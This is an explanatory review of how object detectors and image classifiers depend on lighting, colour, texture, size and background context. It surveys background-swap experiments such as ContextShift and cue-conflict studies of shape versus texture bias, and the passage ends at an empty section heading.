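# Invariance to lighting, texture and size in object detectors: methods, evidence and limits

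## What does it mean to recognise an object rather than its surroundings?

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in a photograph or video frame, marks where each one is and names it. Driving systems use detectors to find pedestrians and traffic lights, and harvesting robots use them to find fruit. Nearly all detectors today are neural networks. Engineers train them on large collections of images in which people have drawn a box around each object and labelled its class.

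Detection is harder than image classification, which gives one label to the whole picture, because the number of objects is unknown in advance. In the setting that *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) describes, the network produces a large, fixed number of candidate objects for every image. Each candidate has a box (four numbers), a probability for each possible class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. A threshold on this score then removes most candidates, and the rest are the detector's output.

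A detector can be right for a poor reason. If nearly all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, a detector that relies on grass as evidence for "cow" will do well on similar photographs but poorly on one of a cow on a beach. A cue is any image property that a model can use as evidence for a class, such as an outline, texture, colour or background. An object's context is everything in the image outside the object. Recognising the object rather than its surroundings means relying on cues that belong to the object, so that the answer stays the same when the scene changes.

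### What goes into an image

A camera records how much light reaches each point of its sensor, usually in three colour bands. That amount depends partly on the strength, direction and colour of the lighting, and on the object's shape, which sets the angle at which each part of the surface faces the light. It also depends on reflectance, the share of incoming light that the surface sends back, which makes paint red or paper white. The object's distance from the camera determines how many pixels it covers, and the background fills the rest of the frame.

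Barrow and Tenenbaum (1978) pointed out in *Recovering Intrinsic Scene Characteristics from Images* that a single brightness value in an image mixes illumination, reflectance and surface orientation (for a matt surface, by multiplying them), and that infinitely many combinations give the same value. A black sheet of paper in bright sun may reflect more light than a white sheet in shadow, yet people still see which sheet is black and which is white.

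Adelson and Pentland (1996), in *The perception of shading and reflectance*, also show that an image alone does not settle which scene produced it, using a story about a theatre workshop. A customer brings in a picture of grey parallelograms and wants a scene that looks just like it. The painter can paint the parallelograms on a flat sheet. The lighting designer can project nine shaped spotlights onto a plain white sheet, and the sheet-metal worker can bend metal of one uniform grey into an odd form that looks right from a single viewpoint. People who look at the picture see a fourth solution, a sheet with stripes of two greys folded into a zigzag. The workshop would charge $47 for this, and between $155 and $278 for the specialists' versions. Adelson and Pentland admit that they picked the prices to make the story come out right, but some equivalent of the prices is still needed to choose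 between scenes that produce the same image.

A detector only has to report an object's class and location, so it need not recover all these factors. For a class such as "car", the lighting, distance and background are nuisances, meaning that they can vary without changing the label. The shape cannot change much, so it is a defining property, one on which the label depends. Whether reflectance is a nuisance or a defining property depends on the class, since a car may be any colour but a ripe strawberry may not.

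### Invariance and covariance

Let x be an image, f a model, and T some change to the image, such as darkening it or sliding its contents to the right. The model is invariant to T if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

for every image x, so that the change in the input leaves the output alone. It is covariant with T if

f(T(x)) = T′(f(x)),

where T′ is a matching change to the output. Invariance is the special case in which T′ does nothing. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), a proposal for adapting a car-safety standard to learned components, gives both equations as things an engineer can write into a specification. Its examples for a pedestrian classifier include invariance to position, snow, lighting level, season and clutter.

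Terminology varies, and many authors call the second property equivariance. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models with NERO* (2023) defines equivariance as the case where input and output undergo the same change, and covariance as the case where the two changes differ in kind but correspond. For convenience, it then uses "equivariance" for both, and for invariance too. *Hierarchical Invariance for Robust and Interpretable Vision Tasks at Larger Scales* (2024) treats invariance and equivariance as special cases of covariance. The broad sense of equivariance suits detectors because their input is pixels and their output is boxes.

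A detector needs some parts of its output to be invariant and others to be equivariant. If a pedestrian moves five pixels to the right, the class should stay "pedestrian" and the box should move by the same amount. If the entire output were invariant, the box would stay in its original position. *Geometric Deep Learning and Equivariant Neural Networks* (2021) describes a simple detector in which the box's anchor point moves with the image, while its width, height and confidence score stay fixed. If the whole image doubles in size, the box's position, width and height all double and the class stays the same.

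When the traffic lights in an image are altered, the correct class may change as well as the correct box. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests traffic-light detectors with twelve kinds of image alteration. Seven imitate weather or camera faults, such as rain, fog, overexposure and motion blur, and should leave the output unchanged. The other five recolour, move, add, rotate or shrink the lights, and the output should change to match. A lamp that goes from red to green must change class. Rotating an arrow lamp may turn "go left" into "go straight", so even a purely geometric change can alter the label. The four detectors tested had trouble with both kinds of alteration. Their mean average precision, the standard detection score, which combines missed objects, false alarms and badly placed boxes, fell by 39.8% on average on the altered images.

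An object's size should change neither its predicted class nor the meaning of its confidence score. A score of 0.7 should mean the same chance of being right for a dog close to the camera and a dog far away. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) found that detectors that search for whatever a text query describes give large objects systematically higher scores than small ones for the same query. In one example, the detector drew correct boxes round small objects but gave them scores of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.09, low enough for any ordinary threshold to discard them. Lowering the threshold produced many false alarms on large objects. Some drop in confidence is reasonable for a distant object, which offers fewer pixels of evidence, but the user still misses the object if its correct box falls below the threshold.

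Invariance is useful only together with accuracy, since a model that labels every image "car" is invariant to everything. It also has a limited range. If any two photographs are brightened enough, both turn plain white and no model can tell them apart. *Feature Dropout* (2022) calls this an "augmentation collision". A useful statement of invariance therefore specifies the change and how large it may be.

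### The colour of the light and the colour of the object

A white van photographed at sunset looks orange because of the light, and a van detector should give the same answer as it would at noon. A strawberry's red, however, is a property of the fruit. Growers judge ripeness by colour, brightness and surface texture, according to *A Novel Public Dataset for Strawberry (Fragaria x ananassa) Ripeness Detection* (2026), so a ripeness detector that was invariant to all three would lose the cues it needs.

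With traffic lights, colour comes close to being the whole definition of the state. The driving dataset *AnchorReasoning* (2026) labels each light with a hand-written rule that checks the hue of its bright pixels against fixed ranges, with no learning at all, and the rule agreed with human annotators on 97.81% of 11,318 lights. (A lamp emits its light instead of reflecting it, but the colour is still the lamp's own and not that of the light falling on the scene.)

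In *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023) measured how much the wrong invariance reduces accuracy on a toy problem. They coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue, made some combinations much rarer than others in the training set, and had networks name both the digit and its colour. Two networks with built-in colour invariance scored 24% and 29%, which is worse than the 33% that reading every digit correctly and guessing the colour would give. An ordinary network scored 72%. The score was 91% for a network whose internal features shift in step with hue, which lets it share what it learns about shape across colours while keeping the colour information.

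Training can also make a network insensitive to colour without anyone intending it. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) studied robot arms controlled by networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. To protect one network against coloured spotlights, they trained it on images with randomly altered colours, including hues from anywhere on the colour circle. The robot then had to pick the red or the blue ball from a pair that differed only in colour. Under normal light, it succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 78.8% without the altered images, and nine in ten of its failures were grasps of the wrong ball. When they varied brightness, saturation, contrast and sharpness but left hue alone, success rose to 95.0%, and it was 88.8% under the spotlight. A second network improved little with the same training (51.3%, against 47.5%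 without it), which Watanabe and colleagues suspect is due to its earlier training.

A hue shift in the pixels can come from a new lamp or a new coat of paint, and the object's own pixels may not show which. No choice of training images fully removes this ambiguity. The surroundings often resolve it, because a red lamp tints everything near the object, while red paint tints only the object. Barrow and Tenenbaum suggest looking at a small patch of painted wall through a tube. Without the wall's edges in view, it is hard to tell fading light from a curving surface. A detector that discarded all context would therefore lose some information about the object itself. Using the scene to work out a ball's colour seems legitimate, but the worry is that a detector will use it to guess that a ball is present.

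A detector's designers have to decide, for each class, which changes in appearance it should ignore, and the choice depends on what the detector is for. Training routinely alters the hue and brightness of images, but *Feature Dropout* notes that telling bird species apart can require colour and telling the time of day can require brightness.

### What ordinary training rewards

Ordinary training, technically called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools all the training images and adjusts the network to make its average error on them as small as possible. Any cue that lowers the error helps, whether it lies on the object or behind it. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, illustrate this with a thought experiment in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network can lower its training error by classifying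 green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on cows on a sandy beach. They call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the wider problem its common name, shortcut learning, and argued that it underlies many of deep learning's failures. A detector cannot ignore the object altogether, since it has to draw a box around it, but the class and confidence it assigns can still depend on the background.

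A small calculation, purely an illustration, shows that no fault in the training is needed for this to happen. Let there be two equally common classes and two cues. The object cue points to the right class 85% of the time and the background cue 95% of the time, and given the class, the two err independently. The weight of evidence in each cue is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

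- object cue: ln(0.85 / 0.15) ≈ 1.73
- background cue: ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.94

The best possible rule adds the weights when the cues agree and subtracts them when they conflict. Since the background's weight (2.94) is larger than the object's (1.73), the rule follows the background in every conflict. The cues conflict in 18.5% of the training images, and the background is right in 77% of those. The rule scores 95% on the training data, while a rule that used the object alone would score 85%, so ordinary training would not select the object-only rule.

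If the background matches the class only half the time, the same rule's accuracy falls to 50%, while the object cue alone would still give 85%. The rule also becomes overconfident when the two cues conflict, still giving its answer a 77% chance of being right when the true figure is 15%.

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, analyse an abstract version of a coloured-digit task with the same structure. The digit's shape indicates the wrong class 25% of the time, and its colour does so 10% of the time in one training set and 20% in the other. Training on the two sets combined produces a predictor that follows colour. When the link between colour and class reverses, so that colour is wrong 90% of the time, this predictor is also wrong 90% of the time, while one that relied on shape would still be wrong only 25% of the time.

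In both examples the background or colour prevails because it is the more reliable cue. Real networks sometimes favour a cue even when it is not the more reliable one. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate a cue's predictivity, how often it is right, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on pictures of a circle and a square, where the colour of each shape was evidence for the class. When both cues were right 90% of the time, the network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, and this bias grew with the difference in size. With a large enough difference, it relied more on the larger shape even when that shape's colour was the less reliable cue. Backgrounds usually cover more of a picture than the objects in front of them. A network may therefore follow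 the background even where the object is the better evidence, and collecting photographs until the two cues are equally reliable may not prevent this.

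## How much do detectors depend on context?

Ordinary training can reward a network for using the background, but only experiments can show how much trained models rely on it. The obvious experiment is to change an object's surroundings, leave the object alone and count the extra errors. Changing only the surroundings is hard, because a new setting usually changes the lighting too, and pasting an object into another photograph leaves artifacts.

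### New places, swapped backgrounds and new styles

Biologists monitor wildlife with camera traps, which take a photograph when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one spot, so a network trained on its photographs can learn the background along with the animals. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained image classifiers on photographs from ten sites in the American Southwest, then tested them on photographs from other days at the same sites and on photographs of the same kinds of animal at nine new sites. The error rate was 19.1% at the familiar sites and 41.0% at the new ones.

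When the test was repeated with images cropped to the box around the animal, which removes most of the background, errors became rarer at both familiar and new sites. The error rate was still higher at new sites (19.6%) than at familiar ones (8.1%), so the background outside the box cannot explain the whole gap. The sites also differed in camera type (some cameras used infrared at night, others a white flash), which changes the pixels inside the box too. Researchers still use these photographs to test classifiers in unfamiliar places, as *WildIng* (2026) does.

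Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, measured how much image classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and made two test sets by pasting each object onto a new background. The background came from another image of the same class in one set, and from an image of a randomly chosen class in the other. Both sets have the same pasting artifacts, so the difference in accuracy measures what the background contributes. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random-class backgrounds for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Networks trained on backgrounds alone named the missing object's class 40% to 50% of the time, against 11% for guessing. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found a background that made a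 network name the background's class instead of the object's.

Both studies measured classification errors, whereas *COCO-O* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested more than 100 detectors. It used 6,782 new images of the 80 everyday classes in COCO, the standard detection dataset, in six settings: bad weather, paintings, handmade objects such as origami, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored a mean average precision of 37.4 on ordinary COCO images and 16.4 on the new ones, with a low of 9.8 on sketches. Most of the older designs did about as badly as expected from their COCO scores, while large pretrained models did better. However, a sketch of a dog lacks the animal's fur and colour as well as its usual background, so these scores don't show how much of the drop is due to context.

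### A test that changes only the context

Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *ContextShift*, set out to vary the context of real objects while preserving the objects' appearance. They began with 4,952 COCO photographs and altered them in three ways:

- They shrank, enlarged, rotated or moved one object within its own scene, and a second network filled the hole it left.
- They replaced the background with a plain colour, a smooth gradient or blurry noise.
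- They pasted the object onto a photograph of a different real scene.

The first two methods produced a dataset of 131,885 images, including 24,121 unaltered copies for comparison. This total excludes the real-scene composites because the software creates them during the test.

To choose the new scenes, they needed a number for how well an object and a scene go together. They used normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For an object class o and a scene type p,

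NPMI(o, p) = [log₂ P(o, p) − log₂ (P(o) P(p))] / [−log₂ P(o, p)],

where P(o) is the share of images that contain the object, P(p) the share that show the scene, and P(o, p) the share that do both. The score is 1 if the two always occur together, 0 if they are independent and −1 if they never meet. Suppose, as an illustration, that 1% of images contain the object, 1% show the scene and 0.5% do both. Chance would give 0.01%, so the pairing is 50 times as common as chance predicts, and the score is 5.64 / 7.64, or about 0.74.

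The counts came from running an object detector for the 80 COCO classes on 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of scene. Pizza scored 0.87 with a pizzeria, about 0 with the inside of a pub and −0.18 with a Zen garden. The detector's own reliance on context may have biased the counts. Zlotnikov and colleagues repeated the count with each of the five detectors under test and got similar scores (correlations of 0.68 to 0.78), but the detectors could all share the same bias.

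Those five detectors cover the main designs. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them, while YOLO26M predicts all its boxes in one pass. Deformable DETR, RF-DETR and D-FINE use transformers, networks that can relate distant parts of an image to each other.

### What new backgrounds do

The main test used 1,079 photographs, each with a single labelled object, and pasted each object onto 30 real scenes ranging from badly to well matched. The table gives the changes relative to the original photographs. The last column is average precision (AP) on the composites as a share of AP on the originals, averaged over the range of matches.

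| Detector | Missed objects | False alarms | All boxes | Share of AP kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | +227% | −42% | −35% | 0.89 |
| RF-DETR | +184% | −53% | −43% | 0.78 |
| YOLO26M | +159% | −48% | −36% | 0.93 |
| D-FINE | +152% | −33% | −31% | 0.87 |
| Deformable DETR | +90% | −61% | −44% | 0.81 |

All five detectors missed far more objects and drew fewer boxes overall. Zlotnikov and colleagues call this prediction suppression and note that AP alone would not show it. For example, Faster R-CNN's misses more than tripled while its AP fell by only 11%.

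The percentages look more alarming than they are because they start from a low base. If a detector goes from missing 5 objects in 100 to missing 16, its misses rise by 220%, but the number it finds falls only from 95 to 84. The low base also explains how Faster R-CNN can have the largest rise in misses yet keep more of its AP than three of the other detectors. In a second test, on photographs with any number of objects, misses rose by between 24% and 72%.

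The fall in false alarms is weaker evidence of context dependence than the rise in misses. Zlotnikov and colleagues chose new scenes in which they could detect no objects, so the composites contained less that a detector could mistake for an object than an ordinary cluttered photograph does. That would reduce false alarms, and the total number of boxes, even for a detector that ignored context.

Pasting could also have caused some of the misses, since the pasted images were compared with untouched photographs. Xiao and colleagues avoided this problem by using pasted images in both of their test sets. Zlotnikov and colleagues tried five ways of blending the object into the scene, from a raw cut-out to heavy smoothing, and the overall pattern held. The drop in detection also depended strongly on how well the scene matched the object, which pasting alone would not explain.

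The number of objects detectors miss depends heavily on how the scenes are chosen. Ranking scenes by how often object and scene occur together, without correcting for how common each is, produced average changes in misses from a 15% fall to a 23% rise, and three of the five detectors missed fewer objects than on the original images. Ranking scenes by a deliberately meaningless score, the similarity of the words' spelling, raised misses by 40% to 126%. An unfamiliar background clearly can make detectors miss objects, but the size of the effect varies too much to summarize as a single percentage.

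Artificial backgrounds did less harm. Misses rose by 13% on average with a plain colour, 20% with a gradient and 32% with blurry noise. These images kept all their labelled objects, which could still provide context for one another, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for real scenes.

### Shrinking, turning and moving the object

Shrinking an object within its own scene raised misses by 106% on average, and rotating it raised them by 94%. Rotation also reduced AP the most, leaving 57% of it. Zlotnikov and colleagues count both as changes of context because they alter how the object relates to its scene, but both also alter the object itself. A shrunken bicycle has fewer pixels and less detail, and the researchers suggest that this loss of detail explains the misses.

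Enlarging an object disturbs its relation to the scene just as shrinking it does, yet misses fell by 9% when objects were enlarged. This suggests that the mismatch with the scene is not the main reason shrinking does harm. The rotation test lacks a control that turns the whole photograph, which would separate the effect of the tilt itself from that of a mismatch with an upright scene.

Moving the object without resizing or turning it comes closest to changing only the context, and it had a mild effect. Misses rose by 16% on average, according to the figures for the separate detectors. A summary table gives the same number with a minus sign, but the separate figures show an increase. The evidence that detectors depend on context therefore comes mainly from the background tests.

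### Lost boxes or lost confidence?

A detector can miss an object because it scores a good box too low, which a lower threshold can fix, or because it produces no good box.

Zlotnikov and colleagues counted an object as having a candidate if some predicted box scored at least 0.01 and its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. In the worst-matched fifth of real scenes, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 22.5%, while the average confidence of the remaining candidates fell by only 3.3%. In the middle fifth, the share fell by 3.6% and average confidence rose slightly. Lowering the score threshold recovered only some of the missed objects.

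The result does not hold for every alteration. Rotation reduced candidates by 1.6% and confidence by 1.4%, and with artificial backgrounds the two losses were also about equal. Also, since the number of raw candidates is often fixed, a "lost" candidate may be a box whose score has fallen below 0.01. If an object's score drops from 0.3 to 0.005, it counts as a lost candidate and is left out of the confidence average, which covers only objects with a candidate in both versions. The effect for a user is the same, because no practical threshold would recover that box, but "no candidate" is a less reliable description of what happens inside the network.

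### Is a perfect match worse than a neutral one?

Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detection was best when object and scene occur together about as often as chance predicts, rather than when the scene was most typical for the object. In the best-matched fifth of scenes, the share of objects with a candidate fell by 9.9%, nearly three times the loss in the middle fifth. They suggest that detectors learn to associate typical scenes with a narrow range of conditions, such as a certain scale or lighting, and that an object pasted into such a scene falls outside that range.

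They then looked for the same pattern in unaltered COCO photographs, sorting 36,335 objects by how well they matched their scene. Compared with the middle fifth, AP was 23% to 35% lower for the worst-matched objects and 6% to 14% lower for the best-matched. Pasting cannot explain these differences, but object size and occlusion might. For example, cars match streets very well, but a street scene may contain dozens of them, many tiny or half hidden. The analysis did not hold size or occlusion constant, so it cannot separate their effects from the effect of how well an object matches its scene.

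The peak also depends on the measure. With the uncorrected frequency score, AP rose at first and then levelled off. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, found no peak when they pasted objects onto ImageNet backgrounds and tested 35 classifiers. They measured the distance between two classes by how much their representations differ in trained classifiers. Accuracy fell steadily from the closest pairings to the most distant, by a total of 9 to 19 percentage points. The curve changed shape when they took distances from a dictionary of word meanings or from a language-trained model. In both studies, badly matched scenes reduced performance. The claim that very typical scenes also reduce it needs a test that controls for size and crowding.

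### Retraining on altered images

If detectors rely on context because object and scene nearly always match in training, adding some mismatched images to the training set should help. Zlotnikov and colleagues retrained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training images plus about 11,000 altered ones, using one kind of alteration for each version, and tested each version on 990 unaltered photographs. With real-scene swaps or any of the four geometric changes, AP rose by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points from a baseline of 87.7%, and misses fell by 8.9% to 21.1%.

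These improvements involve few objects, with misses falling from about 122 to between 96 and 111. AP and misses per image add up to exactly 1 for every version in the results, so the two improvements are the same measurement. The number of boxes rose by 22% to 36%, which is at least 0.19 per image, while the number of objects found rose by at most 0.03 per image, so most of the new boxes cannot be recovered objects.

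The retrained detectors still depended on context. On swapped backgrounds, the baseline kept 35% of its AP, and the version trained on such swaps kept 39%. The same type of detector kept 93% in the main test, so the two tests are hard to compare. Training on rotated objects improved performance on rotated objects far more, raising the share of AP kept from 59% to 82%.

Zlotnikov and colleagues also report that training on swapped backgrounds gave an 11.3-point gain on other kinds of alteration. But they averaged the retrained model's scores over four alterations and the baseline's over five. The fifth, swapped backgrounds, was by far the hardest. When both models are averaged over the same four, the gain is less than one point.

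Blurry-noise backgrounds gave the largest improvement on ordinary photographs, reducing misses by 22%, so the backgrounds did not need to be realistic. The altered images also gave each version about 9% more training data than the baseline, and the experiment used only one detector. The results suggest that such training can improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, but they do little to show that it removes dependence on context.

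### When context helps

Some reliance on context is sensible, especially when the object itself offers little evidence. In the earlier log-odds calculation, if blur cut the object cue's reliability from 85% to 60%, the cue's weight would fall from 1.73 to 0.41, and even a modest background cue should then outweigh it.

Context helps people recognize small objects much more than large ones. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) showed volunteers photographs for a fifth of a second and asked them to name one marked object. With everything outside the object's box hidden, people named 14% of the smallest objects (16 to 32 pixels across) and 67% of the largest. Showing the whole scene multiplied accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by only 1.1 for the largest. A network trained on whole scenes showed the same pattern, with factors of 2.5 and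 1.05. Moderate blurring of the surroundings made no difference, and the benefit vanished only when the blur was severe.

Meivar and Avidan (2026), in *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, found a similar effect of size when they used ten pretrained networks to search for objects of the same class. When they greyed out everything but the object, the networks kept on average 20% of their accuracy for the smallest third of objects and 80% for the largest third. Part of this loss comes from the grey itself, which acts as a new and misleading context. When a search failed, the network's representation of the object had usually moved closer to those of objects on plain backgrounds.

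Detectors use nearby context too. Kayhan and van Gemert (2022), in *Evaluating Context for Deep Object Detectors*, blacked out the surroundings of COCO objects and then restored them step by step. Classification accuracy peaked with about 100 pixels of background on each side, at 90.2% for Faster R-CNN and 87% for YOLOv3, and declined slightly as more of the scene appeared. The effect of context varied widely by class. Without it, Faster R-CNN's accuracy on bottles fell by 61%, while YOLOv3's accuracy on cats, beds and giraffes improved. Overall, YOLOv3 was 4.7% better at classifying objects from the surroundings alone than from the object alone.

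Relying on context can help or hurt a detector, depending on the scene. In *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024) masked the road in a simulated street view, and the number of vehicles a detector found fell from three of four to one. In a related test on real street images, removing the road's features inside the network hurt detection more than removing the sky's, especially for small vehicles. A road is good evidence that a distant object of a few pixels is a car, but a detector that relies on roads may miss a car in a field.

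There is less evidence on partly hidden objects. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) cites earlier work in which context improved detection under heavy occlusion, noise and poor image quality. *Context in object detection* (2025), a review, adds that context narrows the area a detector needs to search. In *Exploring the Bounds of the Utility of Context for Object Detection* (2017), Barnea and Ben-Shahar found that relations between objects can expose a box drawn around background or given the wrong class, but usually not a badly placed box. A box that covers half a car has the same surroundings as one that covers the whole car, so a scene where cars are likely raises the detector's confidence in both.

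A network that ignores backgrounds loses accuracy when the background would have helped. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, trained 340 classifiers and gave each two tests, one with clear objects on random backgrounds and one with degraded objects on their usual backgrounds. Classifiers that did better on the first test tended to do worse on the second, with correlations of −0.94 and −0.88 on two datasets. Because the second test always paired a class with its usual background, it made context look as useful as possible. But Xiao and colleagues found the same tension on ordinary photographs. About 35% of their test images needed the right background for a correct answer, and training on random backgrounds lowered accuracy on the original images.

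Some of this conflict may be avoidable. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) classifies each image twice, once whole and once cropped to the object. It uses the crop's answer if the confidence in that answer, weighted by how clearly the crop contains an object, is higher than the confidence in the whole-image answer. Otherwise it uses the whole-image answer. On photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions, accuracy was 25.7% with the whole image, 39.3% with the crop and 38.4% with the combination. On fungi, whose species are tied to particular habitats, accuracy was 47.6% with the whole image, 45.0% with the crop and 48.2% with the combination.

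## Do vision models use shape, texture or colour?

Besides the background, a network can use an object's shape, texture and colour to recognise it. A network that relies mainly on texture may fail on a cat whose fur is wet or out of focus. Nearly all the evidence on which of these cues networks use comes from classifiers. That evidence matters for detection because a detector's backbone, the part that turns pixels into features, often comes from a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

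### The cue-conflict test

For years, the usual explanation of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small filters across an image, was that they combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first by removing cues from images. Four CNNs recognised objects in greyscale about as well as in colour, but did much worse than people on black silhouettes and edge drawings. This alone does not show that the networks ignore shape, because edge drawings look unlike anything in their training data and that unfamiliarity could cause the errors.

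They therefore made images that look more natural but support two different answers. Style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, gave them a cat with the skin of an elephant. They produced 1,280 such images from 160 objects and 48 textures in 16 categories, then asked ten people and the four networks to name a category for each. The shape bias is

shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t),

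where n_s is the number of answers that match the shape and n_t the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither drop out of the calculation.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, while the networks ranged from 17.2% to 42.9%. ResNet-50, a standard CNN that most later studies also use, had a shape bias of 22.1%. In a separate experiment, people told to ignore the shape and name the texture still tended to name the shape.

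### Training on stylised images

If a network relies on texture because texture predicts the class well in ImageNet, training it on images with uninformative textures should reduce that reliance. Geirhos and colleagues re-rendered every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting and kept the original label. The resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, preserves most outlines, but its textures no longer predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%.

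To check that texture no longer helped identify objects in the stylised images, the researchers tested networks that use only small patches of an image. With patches 9 pixels wide, such a network had the right label among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images but only 10.0% of stylised ones. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on stylised images after training on them. The same architecture can therefore learn to favour texture or shape, depending on the training data.

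A network's bias towards shape or texture depends on its training labels as well as its training images. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) used images whose shape and texture come from different classes, such as a chimpanzee with the texture of a lemon. Networks trained on these images become biased towards shape if the labels give the shape class, and towards texture if they give the texture class. A label that combines both classes discourages either bias.

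Geirhos and colleagues also tested whether training on stylised images helps detection. They put four versions of ResNet-50 into the detector Faster R-CNN and measured mean average precision on the Pascal VOC dataset. The score was 70.7 with training on ordinary images, 74.0 with training on ordinary and stylised images together, and 75.1 when a further round on ordinary images followed. They suggest that shape suits detection because the correct box follows the object's outline. But the version trained only on stylised images, which had the 81% shape bias, scored 70.6, no better than the ordinary one. The mixed training set was also twice as large, so the improvement may come from more varied data rather than from a preference for shape.

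### Preference and reliance

A cue-conflict image shows which cue a network prefers when two disagree. In ordinary photographs of cats, the shape and the fur agree, and the relevant measure is the network's reliance on each cue, which is how much accuracy it would lose without that cue.

How often a network follows a cue in conflicts and how much accuracy it loses without that cue can differ widely. Under the log-odds rule from earlier, if texture is right 86% of the time and shape 85%, the network follows texture in every conflict, so its shape bias is 0%. Yet if the texture disappeared and the network fell back on shape, its accuracy would drop by just one percentage point. This is also a weakness of removal tests, because a small loss may only mean that another cue can stand in for the missing one.

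Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, object to the cue-conflict images. The "textures" contain pieces of shape. For manufactured objects, Geirhos and colleagues often used pictures of many copies side by side, so a network that answers "bottle" when shown a "bottle texture" may have recognised the shapes of the small bottles. Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, which gives it far more area than the object's outline. Hermann and colleagues showed, using circles and squares, that area alone can make a network favour a cue. The people in the original experiment also answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

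### Weakening one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured reliance by weakening a single cue in ordinary photographs. They used 800 images in the same 16 categories and four operations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, meaning the contours of parts, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths fine variation but mostly preserves strong edges.
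- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took the same test. Each saw only one version of any image and chose from written category names. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
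| ResNet50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| MobileNetV3 | 80 | 22 | 76 | 86 |
| CLIP | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet50 lost little accuracy without texture but most of it without local shape. A newer training recipe, with stronger augmentation and longer training, more than doubled the accuracy the same architecture kept without local shape. CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, came closest to the human results.

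Part of the drop to 28% reflects lower confidence, because Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 0.5. When they took the most probable category instead, the figure rose to 36% and the ranking of the cues stayed the same.

The 800 images were also easy, since most were photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% without local shape. Local shape mattered more than texture in 88% of classes. Zebras, corn and spider's webs were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

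Colour mattered least on everyday photographs. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture and close to chance with only colour. But broad categories such as "bird" and "truck" make colour look less important than it is. *The Shape of Events* (Kihara, Yasuki and Taki, 2026) tested an ordinary ResNet-34 on all 1,000 classes. Its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4% in greyscale, so it kept 84% of its accuracy, compared with 92% for the ResNet50 on 16 categories.

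The pattern changes with the kind of image. To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and performance on unaltered images as 1:

relative accuracy = (A_suppressed − A_chance) / (A_original − A_chance).

Networks trained on medical images relied less on local shape than those trained on everyday photographs. Most performed much worse without colour, which carries diagnostic information in stains and skin tones. The chest X-ray dataset was an exception because its images were already grey. In satellite images, fields and housing estates are largely repeating patterns. Reducing texture in these images substantially lowered performance on all five datasets, and removing colour also lowered it.

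### Making the damage comparable

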